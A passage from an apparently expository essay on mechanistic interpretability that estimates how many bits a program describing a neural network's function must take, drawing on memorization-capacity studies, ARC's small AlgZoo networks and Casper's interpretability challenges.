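The program is under 1% of the total in both cases. For GPT-J, exceptions make up 97%. Knowing the mechanism helps shorten the exceptions, because many of the wrong numbers are exactly 10 too high or 10 too low. A code that gives those two errors short labels needs about 3.5 bits per wrong number instead of 7.6, which would save up to 8,000 bits.

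These totals cover only the top answer, not the probabilities of the other tokens, and only a single wording. Accuracy depends on the wording. Kantamneni and Tegmark got much better results after adding an instruction to the bare sum, so each new wording needs its own list of exceptions. Nobody could write out such a list for induction heads, because the possible inputs include every text that fits in the model's context window.

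At 16 bits per weight, Llama3.1-8B takes up 128 billion bits. A 3,760-bit description of its two-digit sums barely reduces that figure, because the same weights also determine the model's answers to everything else. GPT-J still answered 80% of the prompts correctly when Kantamneni and Tegmark set all but 4,587 of its neurons, about 1%, to their average values. Replacing those 4,587 neurons entirely with `a+b` would remove about 38 million input and output weights, only 0.6% of the model, and would probably damage other abilities that use the same neurons.

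The tools that find local programs don't provide a short description of the whole model. Anthropic trained a network with 30 million features to imitate Claude 3.5 Haiku's MLPs, and the network's reconstruction error still averaged 21.7%.

In ordinary text, the rule for when to add is also much harder to write than a pattern that recognizes one prompt. To predict the year in the journal reference, the model has to recognize a citation, identify the journal, retrieve roughly when it began and determine that the volume number counts years from then. Addition is the last step and by far the shortest to describe. A program for the whole prediction would also have to store the journal's starting date, because arithmetic alone can't supply it.

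## Memorised data and small networks without a known short program

No rule gives a journal's starting date, and a counting argument shows that most functions are similarly arbitrary throughout. There are 2ᵏ − 1 bit strings shorter than *k* bits (one of length 0, two of length 1, four of length 2 and so on). Each string encodes at most one program, which computes at most one function, so fewer than 2ᵏ functions have programs shorter than *k* bits. If there are far more than 2ᵏ functions, almost all of them need programs of at least *k* bits.

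### A random answer table for the addition network

Suppose we replace the answers to the 12,769 additions modulo 113 with numbers drawn at random from 0 to 112. There are about 2^87,087 possible answer tables, all equally likely. Fewer than 2^87,067 of them have a program shorter than 87,067 bits, so the chance that some program saves more than 20 bits on the table is under one in a million. The chance of saving more than 100 bits is under one in 10³⁰. This holds for any programming language chosen before the table is drawn. The shortest program is almost certainly little more than the table itself and a line of code to look up the answers.

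A transformer of the size that Nanda and colleagues used could probably memorize such a table. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how much random data small transformers can hold. They trained two-layer networks with about 5,500 to 20,700 parameters on 1,000 to 9,300 examples, drawing every input and answer at random from 115 tokens. Specifying an answer takes log₂115, or 6.85, bits without the network, and −log₂*p* bits with a network that gives the right answer a probability *p*. The difference counts as stored. The total over all examples rises with the number of examples until the network is full, and this maximum grew by 0.785 bits for each additional parameter.

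At that rate, a network with 226,688 weights can store about 178,000 bits, twice the length of the table. Song and Ye also fitted a formula that gives the time needed to memorize data from the share of the network's capacity the data would fill. For this table, it gives about 2,800 passes through the data. Both figures are rough because the two designs differ and the first figure is extrapolated to a much larger network.

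The memorizing network would have the same gap between its raw weights and its table as the addition network, but almost no gap between the table and the shortest program that produces it. A large gap between the raw weights and the table therefore doesn't indicate that the function is simple.

A network too small to store its training answers is better evidence of a rule. Song and Ye trained transformers on half the pairs for division modulo 113. Those answers take about 43,300 bits to list, which at 0.785 bits per parameter would fill a network of about 55,000 parameters. The first networks to get nearly all training and test pairs right were slightly smaller than this, so Song and Ye conclude that training found solutions more compact than the data.

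Networks somewhat larger than the size needed to memorize the data still learned the rule without delay, so having room to memorize doesn't mean that a network will memorize first. Grokking began only at sizes where a network could fit an equivalent amount of random data about as fast as it could learn division. The size at which the two times were equal overestimated where grokking starts by about 48%, but it ranked the ten moduli almost perfectly.

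### How much a language model can store

Facts in a language model resemble the random table more than the addition table, because knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. To measure how many such facts a model can hold, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote short biographies of up to 20 million invented people. A program chose each person's name, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, and the employer determined the city where the person worked.

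Each person in this data has one of 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers. With one bit for the pronoun, this makes about 48 bits of information per person, plus a few more to specify which names occur. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from random weights on the biographies alone, then calculated the minimum number of bits each model must contain to predict the facts as accurately as it did.

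The result was close to 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of widths, depths and datasets, even for models with no MLP layers. By this measure, storing the facts about a million people takes about 28 million parameters. To reach this capacity, the models had to see each fact about 1,000 times in training, in varied wording. With 100 appearances, the capacity of GPT-2-style models fell to 1 bit per parameter. The models could also answer questions about the facts after further training, so they had stored more than particular sentences.

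Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on sequences of random tokens. The length of such a dataset in bits is known exactly. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can use a model's predictions to encode the dataset in fewer bits, and the number of bits saved is the amount memorized. As the dataset grew, this amount levelled off at a maximum that depended on the model's size. For networks with 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters, the maximum averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights.

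Doubling the storage per weight added only 9% to the capacity. Most of the bits in a 32-bit weight hold nothing that the model has learned to reproduce. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same when they reduced the precision of their trained weights. Rounding to 8 bits left the capacity unchanged, while rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

| Measurement | Data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
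| Song and Ye | random labels | 0.785 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 appearances | biographies | 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 appearances | biographies | 2 |
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit weights | random tokens | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit weights | random tokens | 3.83 |

These figures are what training achieved, so a better training method might store more. Song and Ye used strong weight decay and randomly switched off some activations during training, which may explain their low figure. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) shows that a network can learn something that a measurement of storage doesn't count. It tests LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the rest of a language model stays fixed. Each random sequence contained 704 bits. On one model, training an adapter on the largest dataset shortened the code for unseen random sequences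 from 1,068 bits to about 840, because the adapter had learned what random tokens look like in general. But the code for every training sequence remained at least 704 bits long, so the measured storage was zero.

### A floor under the function description length

Stored random data puts a lower limit on the length of any program for the model. Suppose a model shortens the code for a random dataset by *m* bits. The dataset can then be rebuilt from the shortened code and any program for the model's logit function. By the counting argument, the dataset almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, so the program must be at least about *m* bits long.

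This limit applies to every program, including ones nobody has found. Chaitin's theorem restricts what a formal system can prove about the complexity of individual strings, but it doesn't rule out this limit, which relies on knowing how the dataset arose and holds with overwhelming probability rather than certainty.

In Morris and colleagues' comparison of precisions, the largest network has 6.86 million parameters and stored 27.1 million bits. Its weights take up about 220 million bits, at 32 bits each. If the data were truly random, no program that computes the network's logits could be much shorter than an eighth of the length of the weights. For the addition network, the program that computes the answers is 1/100,000 the length of the weights.

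If a language model with 8 billion parameters held 2 bits of unpredictable facts per parameter, its function description length would be at least 16 billion bits. This is again an eighth of the raw weight length at 16 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain together.

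Actual models may store well below their capacity, since real facts are partly predictable from one another and many appear only a few times in the training text. Junk text also reduces capacity. When it made up seven-eighths of the training tokens, the capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20, although marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates undisclosed model sizes from factual knowledge, cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in the Wikidata database would take about a trillion parameters.

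Even if a model with 8 billion parameters used only 1% of a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, it would still contain 160 million bits of facts. That is over 2,000 times the length of the 300-line sorting program that Friedman and colleagues extracted, so a program for the whole model would have to be mostly data.

### A network with 432 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of small recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, all trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest that its researchers studied at length has 432 parameters and was trained to find the second-largest of ten numbers. They couldn't fully explain it, and memorised facts can't be the obstacle, because the task doesn't require any.

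This network reads ten numbers one at a time and outputs the position of the second-largest. Its internal state consists of 16 neurons. At each step it multiplies the state by a 16-by-16 matrix, adds the new number times a weight for each neuron, and replaces negative results with zero. After the tenth number, a final matrix turns the state into ten scores, one for each position. The network is right 95.3% of the time on numbers drawn from a bell curve.

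ARC worked out what five of the neurons do, after rescaling them. Neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of their old values, and neuron 4 takes the new number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. For the inputs 0.5, 1.2 and 0.7, the values are as follows.

| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
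| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The sum is always the largest number so far (or zero, if every number has been negative), and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. Neuron 7 holds the difference between the largest number so far and the latest one. Neurons 6 and 1 hold similar differences, but each leaves one recent number out of the maximum. These features are useful because the maximum changes only if the number left out is the largest, in which case it becomes the second-largest.

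ARC extended this idea to a hand-set network with 22 neurons that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. But the hand-set network doesn't explain the trained one, which has only 16 neurons. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't match them to neurons in its own design. The formulas for the five neurons are also approximate, and the errors grow as the analysis moves on to more complicated neurons.

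ARC requires an explanation to estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without trying out examples. The collection's smallest network for this task has 10 parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers. ARC checked the signs and relative sizes of its weights and showed that it fails in only about 1 in 13,000 cases, which agrees with the measured error rate. The checks add up to about 40 bits of surprise, and ARC considers this a full understanding. The checks go through the network's linear regions one by one, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the same approach is infeasible for ten inputs.

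ARC has set a public challenge to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy as efficiently as random sampling does, and would consider success a major breakthrough. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) conjectures that reasoning from the weights can always do at least as well as any other method, if one also knows how training produced them.

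The 22-character Python expression `x.index(sorted(x)[-2])` gives the position of the second-largest number. It takes 176 bits, compared with 13,824 bits for the network's weights, but the network gives a different answer on 4.7% of inputs. Listing those inputs and the network's wrong answers takes about 0.42 bits per input tested, so after roughly 33,000 inputs the list would be longer than the weights. The errors must have some pattern, since 432 weights produce all of them, but the only known program that reproduces them exactly contains the weights.

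### Tasks with short rules

Researchers in this field typically study tasks whose rules they already know to be short, such as finding the second-largest number. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a series of monthly challenges, includes networks that find the maximum of a list or count the distinct symbols among ten, which Python does with `len(set(x))`. Knowing the rule lets researchers generate unlimited training data and recognize a correct explanation.

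Successful recoveries also can't show how often trained networks have short programs, because researchers chose tasks that had one and often kept only the networks that learned the task best. Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, calls this "streetlight interpretability", after the habit of searching where the light is good. He worries that it encourages the belief that neural networks all run neat programs.

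To test this, Casper trained two networks on rules of his own and challenged others to recover the rules. One network classified images of handwritten digits by how much they differed from one particular image. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked out both its rule and its mechanism. The other was a one-layer transformer that gave a yes-or-no answer for each pair of numbers *x* and *y* from 0 to 112. Casper's rule for it adds 3 to a score if *x*² is less than 200√*y*, subtracts 2 if *y*² is less than 600√*x*, makes two further adjustments, and answers yes if the score isn't negative.

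Nobody recovered this code. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argue that finding it would be intractable because the network never learned it. According to Casper, the network seemed to label each pair by interpolating from nearby pairs, relying almost entirely on its embeddings. He accepted this as a solution and took it as evidence against the idea that networks generally learn programs.

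In *thoughts about the mechanistic interpretability challenge 2*, another researcher later studied the same network and noted that for any fixed *x*, the right answers follow one of six patterns as *y* increases: all yes, all no, or a sequence with one or two switches. For *x* = 30, for example, the answer is no up to *y* = 20 and yes from 21 onwards. The researcher argues that the network learns a rough version of these patterns and uses interpolation only to place the switches. Four of its 1,024 MLP neurons gave the same answer as the whole network for 98.7% of pairs when the residual stream and everything else in that layer were set to zero. The researcher chose those four neurons deliberately and doesn't claim to have confirmed the mechanism.

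The row patterns give a short description even without Casper's formulas. Naming one of six patterns and up to two switching points for each of 113 rows takes at most about 1,800 bits. Casper's code takes about 1,600 bits (200 characters), and the answer table takes 12,769 bits. The network got roughly 180 pairs wrong, so listing the exceptions adds about 1,400 bits to either description. With exceptions included, either description of the network's answers takes about a quarter as many bits as the table, although the first analysis of the network's weights did not produce a program.

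Solvers could not choose the task in Casper's challenges, but Casper still wrote a short rule himself. The challenges therefore test whether researchers can recover a short rule from weights, and provide little evidence about tasks for which nobody knows one.

### Why a failed search is weak evidence

The counting argument applies to tables drawn at random. Training doesn't choose functions that way, so the argument gives no reason to think that a particular trained network lacks a short program. Huang and colleagues' method found no short program for three networks, even though a simple program matched each network's answers on short inputs more than 99% of the time.

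Some tables look random in every practical test but still have short programs. Computers usually produce "random" numbers by applying a fixed formula to a starting number called a seed. A Python program that sets a seed and draws 12,769 answers from 0 to 112 takes about 75 characters, or 600 bits. Ordinary compression software would barely shrink the table. A network that memorized it would have a function description length of about 600 bits for anyone who knew the seed and about 87,000 bits for everyone else.

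The same loophole weakens the floor for networks trained on artificial data. If a generator produced the random tokens from a seed, a script that regenerates them and repeats the training is a description of the finished network, and could be far shorter than the data the network stores. The floor then applies only to descriptions found by someone who can't reconstruct the generator.

Language models get their facts from text that people wrote. No known random seed regenerates that text, so a script that repeats the training would have to include it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. The weights take up about 32 gigabytes and the training text about 7 terabytes, so the script would be over 200 times as long as the weights.
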